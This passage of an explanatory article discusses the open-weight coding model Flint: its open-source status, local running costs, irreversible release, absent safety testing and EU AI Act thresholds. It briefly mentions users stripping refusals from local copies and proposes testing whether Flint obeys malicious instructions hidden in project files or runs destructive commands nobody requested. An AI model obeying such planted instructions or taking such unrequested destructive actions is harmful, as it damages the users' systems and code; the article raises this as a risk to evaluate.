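There is a decent case for calling Flint open source anyway. Its licence meets the OSI's standard for software, and the accounting firm above can do everything it needs to with the weights alone. Hardly any user would retrain a 40-billion-parameter model from scratch, even with all the data. The Apache licence defines source as the preferred form for making modifications, and for someone who wants to fine-tune Flint, that form is the 16-bit weights. An article on All Things Open argues that training data isn't quite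 like source code, because a machine translates source code's explicit instructions directly into the finished software, while data only influences a model through patterns.

With the weights, users can change how Flint behaves, but they can't look up why it behaves that way. If Recursive released the training data, outsiders could search it for solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks and largely settle whether Flint's scores are inflated. They could also check whether Recursive trained on code whose owners had forbidden it. If it released the training code and the Eureka Machine's logs, they could see how much of the work on Flint was done by people.

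The case against calling Flint open source is stronger, mainly because "open weights" already describes releases like it accurately. If "open source" covered them too, there would be no short way to credit developers who publish more. Some companies do publish more, as universities do. Nvidia released training datasets and recipes along with the weights of its Nemotron 3 Super model, according to *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI.

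### What changes when the model runs locally

For a company whose contracts forbid sending code to outsiders, keeping the code on the laptop may be the deciding reason to use Flint. This holds only if the harness doesn't send out parts of the code when it reports usage data or searches the web.

Flint has no usage fees, so the running cost is mostly electricity. An RTX Spark laptop running at 80 watts for eight hours uses 0.64 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 20 cents at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The larger expense is a machine with enough memory.

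Users also control when the model changes. A team that has tested Flint 1.1 in its own setup can keep those exact weights for years, whereas the company behind a hosted model can alter or retire it. But users have to install fixes themselves, so anyone still using Flint 1.0 has its problems with tool calls.

Recursive has very little control over misuse of Flint. A company that hosts its model can check its logs for signs of an attack and close the account responsible. Recursive can't see what people do with Flint on their own machines or stop them from training away whatever refusals the model has. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises this concern about open models in general.

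Recursive can't take Flint back. Thinking Machines Lab, which developed the open Inkling model, calls release "irreversible" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The Apache grant is irrevocable, and others will have copies of the model. The *Inkling* mirror on Hugging Face, for example, is a complete copy that an independent operator offers under Apache 2.0 with no added restrictions. If Recursive deleted Flint's page, anyone with the files could put up a similar mirror.

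### Safety and misuse tests

Recursive doesn't report any safety or misuse evaluation in its launch post. Local Model Watch doesn't mention one in its summary of the 1.1 model card either, although it passes on practical warnings, such as advice to restrict which tools the model may use. Recursive may have run tests without publishing them.

Other developers of open models have published more. NVIDIA's safety card for an open model of similar size lists the test sets and tools AEGIS v2, Garak, RTVLM and VLGuard, along with NVIDIA's own data on child safety and dehumanisation. RTVLM and VLGuard test models that accept images, so they wouldn't apply to Flint. Thinking Machines Lab described how it assessed Inkling, and argues that a developer should consider whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

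Inkling is a far larger model, so expecting the same effort for Flint would be excessive. Much stronger coding models are already available to anyone who wants to write malware, so Flint probably adds little to that danger. Flint's users could be at more risk than the public. A useful test would measure how often Flint follows malicious instructions hidden in a project's files, or runs a destructive command that nobody asked for. A small team could run this test in a few days, and the results would be more useful than another coding benchmark to a company deciding whether to install Flint.

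### How the EU AI Act would apply

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that they may change as technology advances.

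A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this fairly low compute threshold as roughly what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

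The usual estimate of training compute, which Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) also uses, is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor of six is three times the two operations per parameter needed just to run the model. With 2.5 billion active parameters, Flint reaches 10²³ operations at about 6.7 trillion tokens.

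Recursive hasn't published how many tokens Flint was trained on, and the number can't be inferred from the model's quality. Magic, another AI developer, reports that its model predicts text as well as the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro Base after training with about half of GPT-3's compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A training run close to the threshold can therefore produce a good model.

Flint's training probably still took more than 10²³ operations. Ricursive Intelligence trained Ripple-65B on 12 trillion tokens, and training Flint on as many would take 1.8 × 10²³ operations, before counting post-training. Recursive could have afforded this, since it had raised $650 million. Magic puts the cost of its own run at about $0.5 million, and at the same rate 10²³ operations would cost around $0.3 million.

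If Flint does count as general-purpose, Recursive should qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer has to publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. The developer also can't make money from the model in certain ways, such as charging commercial users for a licence or collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is strictly for security (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The exemption doesn't require open training data, so Flint can qualify and still fail the OSI's definition of open source.

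The exemption frees a developer from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Recursive's launch post includes neither, though the company could meet these duties elsewhere. The summary would be the first substantial information about Flint's training data.

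Models that pose a "systemic risk" don't get the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Flint would reach that only after training on about 670 trillion tokens, so this rule almost certainly doesn't affect it.

The accounting firm is even less likely to have to meet a model developer's duties. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Flint's training only just reached 10²³ operations, the firm would have to fine-tune it on more than 2.2 trillion tokens to pass that threshold. Its 50,000 repairs, at 10,000 tokens each, total 500 million tokens.
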